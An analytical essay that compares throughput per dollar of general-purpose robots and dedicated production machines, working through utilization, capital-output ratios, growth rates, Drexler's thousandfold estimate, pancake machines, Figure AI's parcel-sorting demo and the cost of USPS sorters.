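# Output per unit of capital: general-purpose robots compared with dedicated production machines

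## How output per unit of capital is measured, and how it sets a growth rate

Manufacturers make goods with two broad kinds of equipment. A general-purpose robot, which may be a robot arm or a humanoid (a robot shaped roughly like a person), can switch to a different task with a new program and, at most, a new gripper. A dedicated machine does one operation, or a narrow family of operations, at high speed, such as a press that stamps car doors, a filler for drinks cans, or a machine that places components on circuit boards. Similarly, a bakery's slicing machine cuts a whole loaf in one pass but can't halve a roll or cut up a cake, as a baker can with a knife.

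Dedicated machines often make many times more units per hour than a robot doing the same job. But they also cost more and stand idle when nobody needs their one product, so an owner has to compare output per dollar invested in equipment, not just speed. The same ratio would matter on a far larger scale if robots ever build and run an industrial base, because the less capital a given output needs, the sooner that output can replace the capital and add to it. The questions are how large the gap between robots and dedicated machines is once all costs are included, and how much that gap changes how fast such an industrial base could grow.

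### From cycle time to units per hour per $1,000

Cycle time is the time from the start of one unit to the start of the next at the same machine. Take an invented robot that fits a lid on a jar every six seconds. An hour has 3,600 seconds, so the robot does 600 jars an hour. That is its rated throughput, the units per hour it reaches under the maker's ideal conditions. (For a machine that handles several units at once, multiply: a press that stamps four brackets per stroke makes four per cycle.)

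Effective throughput is the number of good units a machine produces per hour, after losses from stoppages, slow running and rejects. For example, lids jam, operators slow the line to prevent jams, and some lids go on crooked. If these problems reduce the robot's output from 600 good jars an hour to 500, its effective throughput is 500.

A machine's installed cost is the maker's price plus the cost of everything else the machine needs before it works. This includes integration (the engineering that ties it into the line), tooling, feeders that deliver parts in the right position, guarding that keeps people out of reach, and commissioning (the testing and adjustment before regular production). Tooling means parts made for one product, such as dies and moulds. It becomes useless when that product is discontinued, even if the machine has many years left.

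Throughput per unit of capital is effective throughput divided by installed cost, given here in units per hour per $1,000. Suppose the jar robot costs $100,000 installed. Suppose also that a capping machine costs $500,000, caps a jar every 0.3 seconds and loses the same share of its output as the robot does.

| | Jar robot | Capping machine |
|---|---|---|
| Cycle time | 6 s | 0.3 s |
| Rated throughput | 600 per hour | 12,000 per hour |
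| Effective throughput | 500 per hour | 10,000 per hour |
| Installed cost | $100,000 | $500,000 |
| Units per hour per $1,000 | 5 | 20 |

The capping machine is 20 times as fast. Per dollar it is only 4 times as productive, because it costs five times as much.

Those figures hold only for the hours in which the equipment runs. Utilization is the share of all hours, 8,760 in a year, in which a machine is making product. A jam in the middle of a shift counts against effective throughput; a night without a shift, or a month without orders, counts against utilization. (Keeping them apart avoids charging for the same lost minute twice.)

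Low utilization can eliminate the dedicated machine's advantage. If the factory sells an average of 2,000 jars an hour over the whole year, the capping machine runs a fifth of the time, and its output falls from 20 units per hour per $1,000 to 4. The factory can buy only as many robots as its orders need and move them to other work when orders dip, so suppose they run 80% of all hours. Their output then falls from 5 units per hour per $1,000 to 4. Capping the 2,000 jars takes either one machine or five robots, and both options cost half a million dollars. The robots cost less than the machine if orders are below this level and more if orders are above it.

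Utilization makes a large difference for real robots too. The market-research firm IDTechEx, summarizing its own modelling in *Humanoid Robots Show Clearer ROI, But Commercial Success Depends on Effective Output* (2026), estimates that a humanoid can pay for itself in about six months at high utilization but needs about 15 months at medium utilization.

### Three reference robots

Comparing one trade with another requires fixed robot prices, and humanoid prices are all over the place.

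The cheaper humanoid robots come from Chinese makers. Unitree, one of the largest, sold 5,215 humanoids in 2025 at an average of 166,400 yuan, according to *首次公开发行股票并在科创板上市招股说明书* (2026), the prospectus for its Shanghai share listing. That is roughly $24,500 at about 6.8 yuan to the dollar, the rate in Global Times' *Shanghai Stock Exchange to review Unitree Robotics IPO on June 1* (2026). The average was 593,400 yuan in 2023 and 260,400 in 2024, but the fall partly reflects a change in models. Unitree sold just five humanoids in 2023, when its only model was full-size, and introduced a smaller, cheaper one the next year. Its rival AgiBot shipped 9,700 humanoids in the first half of 2026 on revenue of nearly 2 billion yuan ($300 million), according to Global Times' *Humanoid robot firms including AgiBot report rapid revenue growth* (2026). That works out to at most about $31,000 per humanoid,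 and less if some of the revenue came from other products. A third Chinese maker, EngineAI, says a humanoid able to do practical tasks now costs less than 100,000 yuan, or about $15,000, according to TechNode's *ENGINEAI says general-purpose humanoid robot costs have fallen below RMB100,000* (2026).

*AGI Will Set Off an Industrial Explosion* (2026), by Damon Binder, a researcher at the funder Coefficient Giving, gives one of the main estimates of how fast an automated economy could grow. Binder cites a price of around $13,500 for Unitree's child-sized G1 and a reported target of $20,000 for Tesla's full-size Optimus, then assumes $30,000 per robot. That looks like a fair low price, since buyers can already get a humanoid robot for that much. It is less clear that a $30,000 robot could do a factory worker's job, since the uses Unitree lists for its humanoids are research, software development,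 teaching, stage performance and customer service.

Western prices are much higher. Edwards (2026), in *Humanoids won't scale on factory floors until costs drop*, reports that one leading developer puts its humanoid at several hundred thousand dollars. Edwards also mentions that the US communications regulator has moved to ban imports of Chinese humanoids, which could make the low price unavailable to American factories. Standard Bots' *How much do robots cost*, a robot maker's price guide, lists humanoids from $150,000 to more than $1 million. Both sources call for some caution because Edwards is chief technology officer of Plus One Robotics, whose warehouse systems compete with humanoids, and Standard Bots sells its own robots. IDTechEx, which has less at stake, gives an average selling price of $114,700 in 2024 and expects about $37,000 by 2030. Forethought's *The Industrial Explosion*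 (2025), a research note on how fast robots could multiply, gives a production cost of $30,000 to $150,000 and uses $100,000. The high price used here is $150,000, the top of that range. Some humanoids cost more, and for a $300,000 robot the result should be halved.

Neither price includes a separate allowance for installation. A humanoid that takes a person's place at a workbench needs less installation than a robot arm does, but it still needs some. The $30,000 figure therefore understates the cost of a humanoid, while $150,000 is enough to cover a mid-priced robot and its installation.

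Order data are a better guide to the price of industrial arms than price lists. North American companies ordered 36,766 robots for $2.25 billion in 2025, or about $61,000 each, according to *Robot Orders Grow 6.6% in 2025*, a release from the industry's trade association, A3. In the first quarter of 2026 they ordered 9,055 for $543 million, or about $60,000 each, according to A3 data reported by the trade outlet I-Connect007. The world average is about half as much. The International Federation of Robotics (IFR) values a year's installations at $16.7 billion in *Top 5 Global Robotics Trends 2026*. Its *Executive Summary World Robotics 2025 Industrial Robots* (2025) reports that the five largest markets installed 431,240 robots in 2024, 80% of the total, which implies about 540,000 worldwide. If both figures are for the same year, the robots cost about $31,000 each.

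All of these are prices for bare robots. *Industrial Robot Integration*, an engineering firm's guide, has an itemized budget for a typical robot cell, meaning the arm together with everything around it:

| Item | Typical spend |
|---|---|
| Arm and controller | $40,000–90,000 |
| Gripper and other tooling | $12,000–40,000 |
| Fixtures and part presentation | $10,000–30,000 |
| Guarding and scanners | $8,000–25,000 |
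| Controls, integration, programming | $35,000–80,000 |
| Commissioning and training | $6,000–15,000 |

The items add up to $111,000 at the low end and $280,000 at the high end, around three times the price of the arm in both cases. The installed cost to use for an industrial arm is therefore three times $60,000, or $180,000. This is near the bottom of Standard Bots' range of $150,000 to $500,000 for a complete system. The $180,000 figure is for the United States; at the world average arm price, the same multiple gives about $93,000.

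| Reference robot | Installed cost | Units per hour per $1,000, if it makes 100 good units an hour |
|---|---|---|
| Humanoid, low price | $30,000 | 3.3 |
| Humanoid, high price | $150,000 | 0.67 |
| Industrial arm | $180,000 | 0.56 |

A cheap humanoid could work at a sixth of the arm's pace and still match it per dollar.

### From capital to a growth rate

The capital-output ratio, k, is the value of capital needed per unit of annual output. Output here means value added, which is sales minus the cost of purchased materials. Without that subtraction, a stamping plant's output would include the value of the steel it buys. A factory with $1 billion of equipment and buildings that produces $0.5 billion of value added a year has a k of 2 years.

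k depends directly on throughput per unit of capital. A year's output per $1,000 of equipment is the hourly throughput per $1,000 multiplied by utilization, 8,760 hours and the value the operation adds to each unit. If putting a lid on a jar adds one cent, the jar robot at 80% utilization produces about $350 a year per $1,000, so its k is 2.9 years. The capping machine has a k of 0.7 years if orders keep it equally busy.

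Now suppose that all output goes into new capital. A stock of capital K produces K/k in a year. Wear and obsolescence remove a fraction d of the stock over the same year, which is depreciation. The stock therefore grows by K/k − dK a year, and dividing by K gives the growth rate:

g = 1/k − d

A stock growing steadily at rate g doubles in 0.693/g years, where 0.693 is the natural logarithm of 2. With k = 2 and d = 0.08, the stock grows at 0.5 − 0.08 = 0.42, or 42% a year, and doubles in 0.693/0.42 = 1.65 years.

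Depreciation of 8% a year is about right for machinery. Unitree writes off its production machines over ten years, less a 5% residual value, which comes to 9.5% a year. Using 9.5% instead of 8% lengthens the doubling time only to 1.71 years. Accounting lives are a rough guide to physical ones, but at this value of k the doubling time is not very sensitive to small errors in d.

The formula applies only to a collection of equipment whose parts can together build more of everything in the collection, including mines and power stations. A capping machine cannot build another capping machine, so its k of 0.7 lowers the capital needs of one small step in a long chain but does not mean that anything doubles in six months. For an economy of many industries, the counterpart of g is the maximum growth rate, also called the von Neumann growth rate after the mathematician John von Neumann. This is the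 fastest steady growth that the economy's production methods allow if all output goes back into production. The simple formula also gives doubling times that are too short because it leaves out lead time, the wait between committing resources to a machine and getting product from it.

### Payback is not doubling

Payback time is how long capital takes to produce output equal to its own replacement cost. It equals k, so the factory with k = 2 pays back in two years. Forethought treats payback time as the doubling time, though the two can differ. In its example, which uses the same numbers, a $1 billion factory producing $0.5 billion a year takes two years to double.

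That would be correct if the owners stored every new machine and switched them all on at the end of the second year. If each machine starts work as soon as it is built, the new machines produce machines too, and the stock compounds like interest in a savings account. Without depreciation, it then doubles in 0.693 × 2 = 1.39 years and reaches 2.72 times its original size by the end of the second year.

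Depreciation, by contrast, lengthens the doubling time. At 8% a year the doubling time is 1.65 years, still shorter than the payback time. At about 15% the two are equal, and at higher rates doubling takes longer than payback. This could matter for robots, whose working lives may be short. Unitree writes off its office and other equipment over three to five years, or 19% to 32% a year. If all capital wore out at 19% a year, the factory would still pay back in two years but would need 2.2 years to double.

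Calculating a robot's payback time from the wage it saves can mislead even more. Binder's $30,000 robot replaces a worker who costs $30 an hour, so it covers its price in 1,000 hours of work, or six weeks of running around the clock. That is an excellent deal for the buyer, but it is a poor guide to growth, because the robot produces nothing without the machines, buildings and power supply around it, and k has to include them all.

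### Why a robot counts as capital and a wage does not

An employer pays for a worker's hours as they are worked and owns no asset afterwards. Unitree's accounts, for example, charge ordinary wages to the period in which staff do the work, but record machinery as an asset and spread its cost over ten years. A robot must be built from the economy's output before it can do any work, and it wears out. Binder therefore treats the robots and chips that replace workers as more capital goods for the economy to produce.

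A hypothetical factory has $10 million of equipment, adds $5 million of value a year and employs 50 people at $50,000 each. Counting equipment alone, k is 2. Wages total $2.5 million a year, so only half the output is available for reinvestment. The factory therefore grows at 25% − 8% = 17% a year and doubles in 4.1 years. It can sustain that rate only while its owners can find more people to hire.

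If the factory replaces each worker with one low-price humanoid that works equally well, the wage bill disappears and capital rises to $11.5 million, so k is 2.3 and the factory's capital doubles in just under two years. With high-price humanoids, capital is $17.5 million, k is 3.5 and doubling takes 3.4 years. If the high-price humanoids also work at half a person's pace, the factory needs 100 of them. Capital is then $25 million, k is 5 and doubling takes 5.8 years, longer than with paid workers.

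## Chains of single-motion machines: Drexler's thousandfold estimate

Eric Drexler, an engineer best known for work on nanotechnology, argues in *Toward deep automation* that simple, fast machines that nobody calls robots already make most of the motions in mass production. Humanoids, in Drexler's view, suit only the manual jobs that people still do in otherwise mechanized factories. Drexler therefore thinks the factory in the last example, where a humanoid replaces each worker, is the wrong picture of an automated factory. Drexler estimates that chains of simple machines could produce 1,000 times as much per dollar as general-purpose robots. The idea has roots in nanotechnology. *The physical basis of high-throughput atomically precise manufacturing* (Drexler, 2013) describes factory-style systems in which programmable or specialized devices guide molecules into place.

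### A thousand motions, a thousand devices

Suppose that making a product takes 1,000 motions, such as lifting a part, pressing it in and turning a screw. One robot can make all the motions in sequence, so 1,000 robots can work on 1,000 products at once. A line of 1,000 simple devices, each making one motion before the product moves on, can also work on 1,000 products at once. Once the line is full, it finishes a product in the time one motion takes. At equal speed, the 1,000 devices therefore make as many products as the 1,000 robots.

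Drexler then supposes that a single-motion device costs a hundredth as much as a robot and works ten times as fast, so its throughput per dollar is 100 × 10 = 1,000 times greater. Both are assumed round numbers, not measurements. Here is what they imply if the robot is the $180,000 industrial arm and needs one second per motion:

| | Ten robot arms | Chain of 1,000 devices |
|---|---|---|
| Installed cost | $1.8 million | $1.8 million |
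| Time per motion | 1 s | 0.1 s |
| Products per hour | 36 | 36,000 |
| Products per hour per $1,000 | 0.02 | 20 |

The ratio does not depend on the number of motions. A product that takes 200 motions needs a chain that costs as much as two arms, and the chain still makes 1,000 times as many products as the two arms would.

But at 36,000 products an hour, the chain would make 315 million a year, and very few products sell in such numbers. When the inkjet printer market took off in 1993, Hewlett-Packard's target was 300,000 printers a month, according to *Manufacturing Systems Overview*, a set of MIT lecture slides (Gershwin 2018). The chain would make a month's supply in little more than eight hours and then stand idle. Making as many with robot arms would take 114 of them, working around the clock and costing about $20 million. The chain would still be 11 times cheaper, but this is far less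 than the thousandfold estimate. For a product that sells 315,000 a year, ten arms could keep up and the chain would have no advantage.

### Why a single motion can be fast

Much of the speed advantage comes from distance. Suppose a device speeds up at a constant rate a for the first half of a move and brakes at the same rate for the second half. The first half covers a distance d/2 in a time t/2, so d/2 = ½a(t/2)², and the whole move takes

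t = 2√(d/a)

At an acceleration of 10 metres per second squared, roughly that of a falling object, a 1-metre reach takes 0.63 seconds and a 4-centimetre stroke takes 0.13 seconds. The stroke is 25 times shorter but only 5 times quicker, because time grows with the square root of distance.

Mass has a similar effect. Acceleration is force divided by mass, so a device with a quarter of the moving mass and an equally strong motor needs half the time. A robot arm has to swing its own links and some of its motors along with the part, while a single-motion device may move little more than a gripper. With a 25th of the distance and a quarter of the mass, the device is ten times as fast, which is Drexler's figure. (Small devices often have weaker motors too, which takes back some of the gain.)

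The device also saves time because it doesn't have to search for the part or shift its grip. The part always arrives in the same place and position. A mechanical stop or a cam (a rotating piece whose shape pushes another piece through a fixed movement) can end the motion in the right place without a computer correcting the path. Camillo writes in *Options for Pick and Place*, a trade-magazine survey, that cam-driven units are accurate, durable and usually faster than air-driven ones. But changing the motion requires cutting a new cam.

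Real devices are about as fast as the formula predicts. Camillo describes a unit made by Weiss that lifts a 1-kilogram load 40 millimetres, carries it 120 millimetres across and lowers it again in 0.64 seconds, including gripping. For an acceleration of 10 metres per second squared, the formula gives 0.47 seconds for the three moves alone.

Some robots are just as fast, which is a problem for Drexler's estimate. In the table below, the figures for the Schunk unit and the Stäubli robot come from Camillo, those for Festo's picker from the trade notice *Festo high speed picker*, and those for the Pick-O-Mat from Engineer Live. The Pick-O-Mat uses one central drive to run up to 24 modules.

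| Equipment | Type | Time per part |
|---|---|---|
| Schunk PPU-P | Dedicated, air-driven with a cam | 0.63 s |
| Festo high-speed picker | Dedicated, air-driven | 0.6–1 s |
| Weiss Pick-O-Mat | Dedicated, cam-driven | 0.8 s |
| Stäubli TP80 | Four-axis robot arm | 0.3 s |

The Stäubli arm carries only 1 kilogram and reaches 80 centimetres, but it is a general-purpose robot and about twice as fast as the Schunk unit. A tenfold advantage is plausible only against slower robots, such as a humanoid that takes six seconds to move a part. Some dedicated machines are faster than any of these. In Assembly Magazine, the machine builder Transformix cites assembly rates of 200 to 600 parts a minute, or 0.1 to 0.3 seconds per part. Machines that place electronic components gain further speed by using many heads at once.

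### What a station costs

A hundredth of a robot's price is $1,800 for the industrial arm, $1,500 for the high-price humanoid and $300 for the low-price one. Falling robot prices have made this part of the estimate harder to meet. Drexler's example of robot cost is a single robotic hand that sold for €110,000 in 2022, several times what a whole humanoid can cost now.

An air cylinder and its valve may cost only a few hundred dollars, but a working station also needs a frame, sensors, controls and a way to get parts to it, which can make it far more expensive. Hewlett-Packard spent $25 million on Eclipse, an automatic system that assembled the core of its printers in 100 steps of nine seconds each. The company installed two Eclipses, so each station cost $125,000 if the money paid for both and $250,000 if it paid for one. Those are 1990s dollars, worth about twice as much today.

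An Eclipse station therefore cost about as much as a robot arm, not a hundredth as much. Each nine-second step probably included several motions, but the cost per motion would still have been tens of thousands of dollars.

Throughput per dollar was no better than an industrial arm's. After an improvement that cost another $1.4 million, Hewlett-Packard's factory could assemble 250,000 units a month, or 1.3 steps per hour per $1,000 when averaged over every hour of the month. An arm that completed a step every nine seconds would perform 2.2 steps per hour per $1,000. The comparison slightly favors the arm, because it leaves out the extra grippers and feeders the arm would need to handle 100 different steps and assumes that Eclipse ran around the clock, which it may not have. Even so, Eclipse is unlikely to have had even a tenfold advantage, let alone the thousandfold one Drexler estimated.

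Dedicated machines do get down to a hundredth of a robot's price when manufacturers make them in huge numbers. Moulin (2025), in *Beyond the humanoid hype*, compares a $1,000 dishwasher with humanoids at $50,000 to $250,000. Dishwasher makers spread the cost of design and tooling over a great many identical machines. Eclipse had only one kind of product to assemble and one customer to pay for its development. (A dishwasher also leaves the loading and unloading to someone else.)

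Feeders and transport add to the cost of the chain. Camillo notes that cam-driven units work best when they pick up small, separated parts from fixed locations, so other equipment has to separate the parts and put them there. In the robot-cell budget from *Industrial Robot Integration*, fixtures and part presentation cost at least $10,000. Suppose 100 of the chain's 1,000 motions each add a new kind of part, and feeding each kind costs $10,000. The feeders then add $1 million to the $1.8 million chain. If moving the product accurately from station to station costs $1,000 per station, that adds another $1 million. Together, these additions cut throughput per dollar by about half, even without counting breakdowns.

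### When one station stops the line

When one of 1,000 separate robots breaks down, the other 999 keep working, but one stoppage halts a whole chain if there is no room to store products between stations. If each of 1,000 stations is available 99.9% of the time and can break down even while the line is stopped, all of them are available at once, and the line runs, only 0.999¹⁰⁰⁰, or about 37%, of the time. If each station is available 99.99% of the time, the line runs about 90% of the time.

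These figures are slightly pessimistic, since most machines fail only while they are working. Gershwin (2016), in *Single-part-type, multiple stage systems*, gives the formula for that case, known as Buzacott's formula:

share of time running = 1 / (1 + total repair time per hour of running)

A station with 99.9% availability needs 3.6 seconds of repair for every hour it runs. A chain of a thousand such stations needs an hour of repair for every hour it runs, so it runs half the time. If each station has 99.99% availability, the chain runs 91% of the time. Unreliability could therefore reduce Drexler's factor of 1,000 to 500, or to 370 on the harsher assumption. This reduction matters less than the price of a station, and hardly matters for a chain with orders for only eight hours a month.

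Planners can easily miss this problem, as Hewlett-Packard's did. They expected about 370,000 units a month, assuming that each Eclipse machine would be about 99% efficient and that every step would take nine seconds. (By Buzacott's formula, 100 stations at 99% run half the time, much like 1,000 at 99.9%.) The first two machines stopped more often than assumed and many steps were slower, so the projection fell to 125,000.

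The remedy was to add buffers, which are spaces between stations for part-finished products. While a station is down, the stations after it use up the stored products and the stations before it fill the empty space, so a short stoppage doesn't spread. The new buffers held about 30 minutes' worth of material, a small multiple of the average repair time. They were the $1.4 million improvement, and they doubled the projected capacity for less than 6% of the original investment.

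Nine buffers could likewise divide Drexler's chain into ten sections of 100 stations. If each station were available 99.9% of the time, each section would run 91% of the time. With large enough buffers, the whole line would run nearly as much. The buffers take up floor space and need handling equipment, and the products waiting in them tie up money.

### Machines that AI designs

Drexler expects AI to matter most as a designer of machines. Designing each device in a chain of 1,000 special devices and making its parts can be a costly bottleneck. In Drexler's account, generative models do the design work, and computer-controlled machine tools and 3D printers make the parts with little labour. If production grows enormously, factories could mass-produce the single-motion machines too, which would bring their prices closer to those of dishwashers.

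The possible saving depends on how much of a special machine's cost is engineering. If engineering is a fraction e of the cost and AI makes it free, throughput per dollar rises by a factor of 1/(1 − e). If engineering is half the cost, throughput per dollar doubles. A hundredfold rise would require engineering to be 99% of the cost.

There is little evidence on engineering's actual share of the cost. MEG (2023), a Japanese maker of assembly equipment, calls the design and production of special fast pick-and-place units "extremely labor-consuming", though it says so while advertising its standard units. In the robot-cell budget, controls, integration, programming, commissioning and training make up a little over a third of the total, so free engineering would raise throughput per dollar by a factor of about 1.5. The share is probably larger for a one-off machine, where almost every part needs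 designing. But cutting the cost of a $125,000 Eclipse station to $1,800 would mean removing more than 98% of it, and some of that cost is metal, motors and assembly.

AI can make robots cheaper too. In March 2025 Drexler added an example from BBC News about a Chinese company whose chess-playing robot needed an arm that would have pushed its price to around $40,000. The company says that using AI for some of the engineering brought the cost down to $1,000. If this happens to robots in general, the gap between them and dedicated machines could narrow even as both get cheaper.

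Drexler's argument is also harder to apply to a fast-growing economy. Drexler considers the assembly of special machines one of the least important jobs to automate, because it is infrequent. That is reasonable for a factory that runs the same line for years. But an industrial base that reinvests all its output constantly builds machinery, and general-purpose robots could do much of that work until demand for each type of machine is large enough to justify a dedicated line.

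### Pancakes, bowls and commercial interests

Several business leaders also favour specialized machines and have a financial stake in them. Travis Kalanick, a founder of Uber, now runs Atoms, which aims to automate restaurants, mines and transport. SiliconANGLE (2026) reports that he promises "gainfully employed robots", meaning specialized robots with productive jobs. Atoms raised $1.7 billion in July 2026 (Dina, 2026, *Kalanick raises $1.7B for Atoms, and Uber invests too*). The venture capital firm a16z led the investment, and its co-founder Ben Horowitz is joining the Atoms board. In *Travis is Back*, Horowitz and Danco (2026) call specialized robots far better suited than humanoids to most physical work.

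Moulin, the source of the dishwasher comparison, is chief executive of Exotec, which sells warehouse robots. Moulin accepts that humanoids could make sense where tasks vary widely, but expects purpose-built systems to win wherever work is predictable. However, Moulin also says that most purpose-built robotics companies promise payback in about five years, while IDTechEx estimates 6 to 15 months for humanoids. The humanoid estimate comes from a model and may well be too optimistic, but the two figures are hardly evidence that specialized robots are the better investment.

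An example credited to Kalanick has 100 humanoids making 1,000 pancakes an hour, or ten each. People are much faster. Guinness World Records' *Most pancakes made in one hour (individual)* gives the record as 1,127. Guinness's *Largest serving of pancakes* is a better guide to a working pace. It reports that 18 chefs made 13,000 in seven hours, or about 100 per chef per hour, though sharing six griddles may have slowed them down.

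The ChefStack, a small pancake machine, made 200 pancakes an hour and cost $3,500, according to Popular Science's *ChefStack Automatic Pancake Machine* (2009). Another small machine makes up to 180 an hour and sells for 28,267 riyals, or about $7,500, according to a current Saudi listing, Ekuep's *Popcake Automatic Pancake Machine for Restaurants & Hotels*.

| | Pancakes per hour | Cost | Pancakes per hour per $1,000 |
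|---|---|---|---|
| Low-price humanoid, Kalanick's pace | 10 | $30,000 | 0.33 |
| High-price humanoid, chef's pace | 100 | $150,000 | 0.67 |
| Low-price humanoid, chef's pace | 100 | $30,000 | 3.3 |
| Popcake | 180 | $7,500 | 24 |
| ChefStack (2009 price) | 200 | $3,500 | 57 |

If a humanoid works at Kalanick's pace, the Popcake is about 70 times as productive per dollar as even the low-price humanoid. If it works at a chef's pace, the Popcake is 7 times as productive per dollar as the low-price humanoid and 36 times as productive as the high-price one. The machine figures are rated speeds, but the humanoids' costs leave out the griddle.

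If a hotel serves pancakes for three hours a day, its pancake machine is idle for the other 21. A humanoid could clean rooms in that time, which would eliminate the machine's sevenfold advantage. Dedicated equipment does better in a pancake factory. Sigma Equipment's *Used Complete Bakery Pancake Production Line* advertises a line that makes 29,000 small pancakes an hour. Matching it would take 290 humanoids working at a chef's pace, which would cost $8.7 million even at the low price, so the line produces more per dollar if it costs less than that.

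Kalanick's restaurant product is Bowl Builder, an automatic line that fills up to 300 bowls an hour with rice, meat and vegetables. Atoms has not published its price. Restaurant Business' *Travis Kalanick's plan to reshape restaurants isn't adding up* reports that people still have to prepare all the ingredients, and that the machine can't handle sticky foods or long noodles. Atoms says Bowl Builder cuts labour costs by 30% to 50%. A rival machine used at about 20 restaurants in the Sweetgreen chain has cut labour costs by 7% to 8%.

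## Sorting parcels: Figure's humanoids and automatic sorters

The pancake comparison relied on a guess at how fast a humanoid works, but for parcels the pace has been measured. In May 2026 Figure AI, a Californian company whose earlier robots loaded parts at a BMW plant, livestreamed its Figure 03 humanoids handling packages for 200 hours.

### Two hundred hours at a conveyor belt

The robot had to find the barcode on a package, pick the package up and place it barcode-down on a conveyor belt so that a reader underneath could scan the label, according to Asia Business Daily's *Will Parcel Sorting Part-Time Jobs Disappear?* Plastic mailers and padded envelopes make this harder because they fold and crumple. Figure AI's *Scaling Helix*, the company's account of the same task with an earlier robot, describes how the robot learned from human demonstrations to pat wrinkled plastic flat so that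 the scanner could read the barcode. The robot also keeps a short visual memory, so it doesn't have to check the same side of a package twice.

Figure planned a single eight-hour shift on 13 May. When nothing broke, the company kept the robots running for more than eight days, and they handled 249,560 packages, according to heise online's *Figure AI demonstrates robot in 200-hour work deployment*. That is 1,248 an hour, or one every 2.9 seconds, compared with 4.05 seconds for the earlier robot.

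The pace hardly changed during the run. Jungco (2026), in *Figure Humanoid Robots Sort Packages Non-Stop in 24/7 Demo*, reports about 50,000 packages after 40 hours, and The Rundown Robotics reports more than 140,000 after 110 hours. Both counts average between 1,250 and 1,300 packages an hour.

During the livestream, Figure also held a ten-hour contest between its robots and an intern named Aime. Aime won by 12,924 packages to 12,732, according to a post by Figure's chief executive, Brett Adcock, reproduced in ForkLog's *Figure AI's robots defeated by human in parcel sorting contest* (2026). Adcock said Aime averaged 2.79 seconds per package and the robots 2.83.

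That average includes Aime's breaks, so he was faster while working. According to Humanoid Guide's *Figure AI humanoid robot nearly matches intern in sorting test*, he stopped for lunch, while the robots swapped places about once an hour and kept the station running. ProPakistani's *Human Intern Beats Humanoid Robot at Its Own Game* (2026) adds that the robots briefly took the lead around hour five, when he went to the bathroom. If his breaks totaled half an hour, he handled a package every 2.65 seconds while at the belt. He finished with a sore forearm, while the robots continued sorting for days.

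The package counts include mistakes. Robots dropped some packages and knocked others off the belt. In *Figure 03 8 hour shift livestream (sorting packages)*, a viewer's notes on a robotics mailing list, Timm (2026) describes nearly perfect placement of soft packages but many boxes with the label facing sideways. Figure put the earlier robot's success rate at about 95%. At that rate, the livestream robots would have placed 1,186 packages an hour correctly. This barely changes output per dollar, but somebody would have to deal with about 60 badly placed packages an hour.

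Outside experts had larger doubts. Humanoid Guide's *Figure AI humanoids demonstrate 24-hour sorting in livestream*, a summary of Business Insider's reporting, quotes Ayanna Howard, a roboticist and dean of engineering at Ohio State University. Howard found the endurance impressive but said the robots looked more like a "science project" than a system ready for a real logistics centre, and pointed out that they did only a small part of sorting. Jesse Coors-Blankenship, an investor, said the belt was a large loop that kept bringing the same packages back. The robots therefore never had to wait for a truck, and may have handled less variety than a real centre receives.

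Some viewers suspected that people were controlling the robots remotely, which would have added an operator's wage to the cost of running each robot. Adcock denied this, but nobody outside Figure has audited the run.

### One station, three robots

Only one robot worked at a time while two others waited on chargers behind it, and Timm saw a swap every hour. Asia Business Daily reports that one robot, Gary, worked for 7 hours and 44 minutes and placed about 10,000 packages, but heise online gives the battery life as about four hours. The figures for Gary probably describe the whole team's work since the stream began.

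The 1,248 packages an hour is therefore the throughput of one station. Keeping that station busy took three robots, so throughput per robot owned was 416 packages an hour. Output per unit of capital depends on this lower figure, because the owner also pays for the robots that are charging.

Three may even be too few, since viewers and staff named five robots during the run. Rose replaced Frank on the second day, and Timm found no explanation for the change. Adcock had said that a robot with a fault could leave for maintenance while another took over. His "zero failures" may therefore mean that the station never stopped, even if some robots developed faults.

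Figure has not published a price for the robot. According to *Figure CEO Brett Adcock* (Koetsier, 2026), Adcock told employees in November 2026 that the Figure 03 costs 90% less than its predecessor, but he gave no dollar amount. The table below uses the two reference prices for humanoids.

| Robots needed per station | Packages per hour per robot | Per $1,000, at $30,000 a robot | Per $1,000, at $150,000 a robot |
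|---|---|---|---|
| One | 1,248 | 42 | 8.3 |
| Three | 416 | 14 | 2.8 |
| Five | 250 | 8.3 | 1.7 |

A humanoid that stands at the same belt all day doesn't really need a battery. If it could run from a power cable, one robot might be enough. But Timm suspects the robots also need to cool down after an hour of such fast work, and a cable wouldn't help with that.

### How a sorter reads and routes parcels

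An automatic sorter can read labels facing almost any way, so parcels don't need to be turned. They ride through a scan tunnel, a frame with cameras pointing at the belt from several directions. The US Postal Service's newer machines photograph all six sides of each parcel, according to FreightWaves' *USPS installs speedy, next-gen package sorting machines*.

The sorter then sends each parcel to its destination. In a cross-belt sorter, each parcel travels on its own small carriage, one of hundreds in a moving loop. The top of the carriage is a short crosswise belt. When the carriage reaches the right chute, the belt turns briefly and carries the parcel off sideways. A tilt-tray sorter works the same way, except that the carriage tips the parcel into the chute. The Postal Service's newer machines instead use a conveyor with built-in powered rollers.

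All the carriages move at once, much like the stations in Drexler's chain, so the sorter can deliver more than one parcel a second even though each parcel spends minutes on the loop. According to Expo21XX, parcels at a British hub with 2.7 kilometres of sorters leave the building three to seven minutes after they enter it. The Postal Service's largest sorter, in Avondale, Arizona, is nearly as big as three football fields and can process 50,000 packages an hour, 40 times the pace of Figure's station.

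### What sorting capacity costs

Sorter prices are hard to find, but some can be calculated from government audits. The USPS Office of Inspector General's *The Single Induction Package Sorter Machine Deployment and Performance* (2023) examines 93 mid-sized machines that the Postal Service installed in 2021 and 2022. The published version blacks out the average cost but values 21 machines at $38.3 million, or $1.8 million each. The machines averaged 2,719 packages an hour in actual use, or 1.5 packages per hour per $1,000 of machine value.

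An older and larger model, the Small Package Sorting System, did slightly worse. The Postal Service paid over $141 million for 33 of them, and they averaged 4,737 packages an hour, according to the USPS Office of Inspector General. That comes to 1.1 packages an hour per $1,000.

Companies often announce both the investment in a whole sorting centre and its capacity. The figures below come from DHL Group for Robakowo in Poland, Post & Parcel's *UPS opens new Dutch “super hub” in Eindhoven*, Soland's *DHL inaugurates Lyon gateway*, and DHL for Vantaa in Finland. The conversion rate is $1.15 to the euro.

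| | Cost | Parcels per hour | Per hour per $1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single Induction Package Sorter | $1.8 million | 2,719 (achieved) | 1.5 |
| Small Package Sorting System | $4.3 million | 4,737 (achieved) | 1.1 |
| DHL, Robakowo | $207 million | 45,000 (rated) | 0.22 |
| UPS, Eindhoven | $150 million | 29,000 (rated) | 0.19 |
| DHL Express, Lyon | $139 million | 17,500 (rated) | 0.13 |
| DHL Express, Vantaa | $115 million | 6,500 (rated) | 0.06 |

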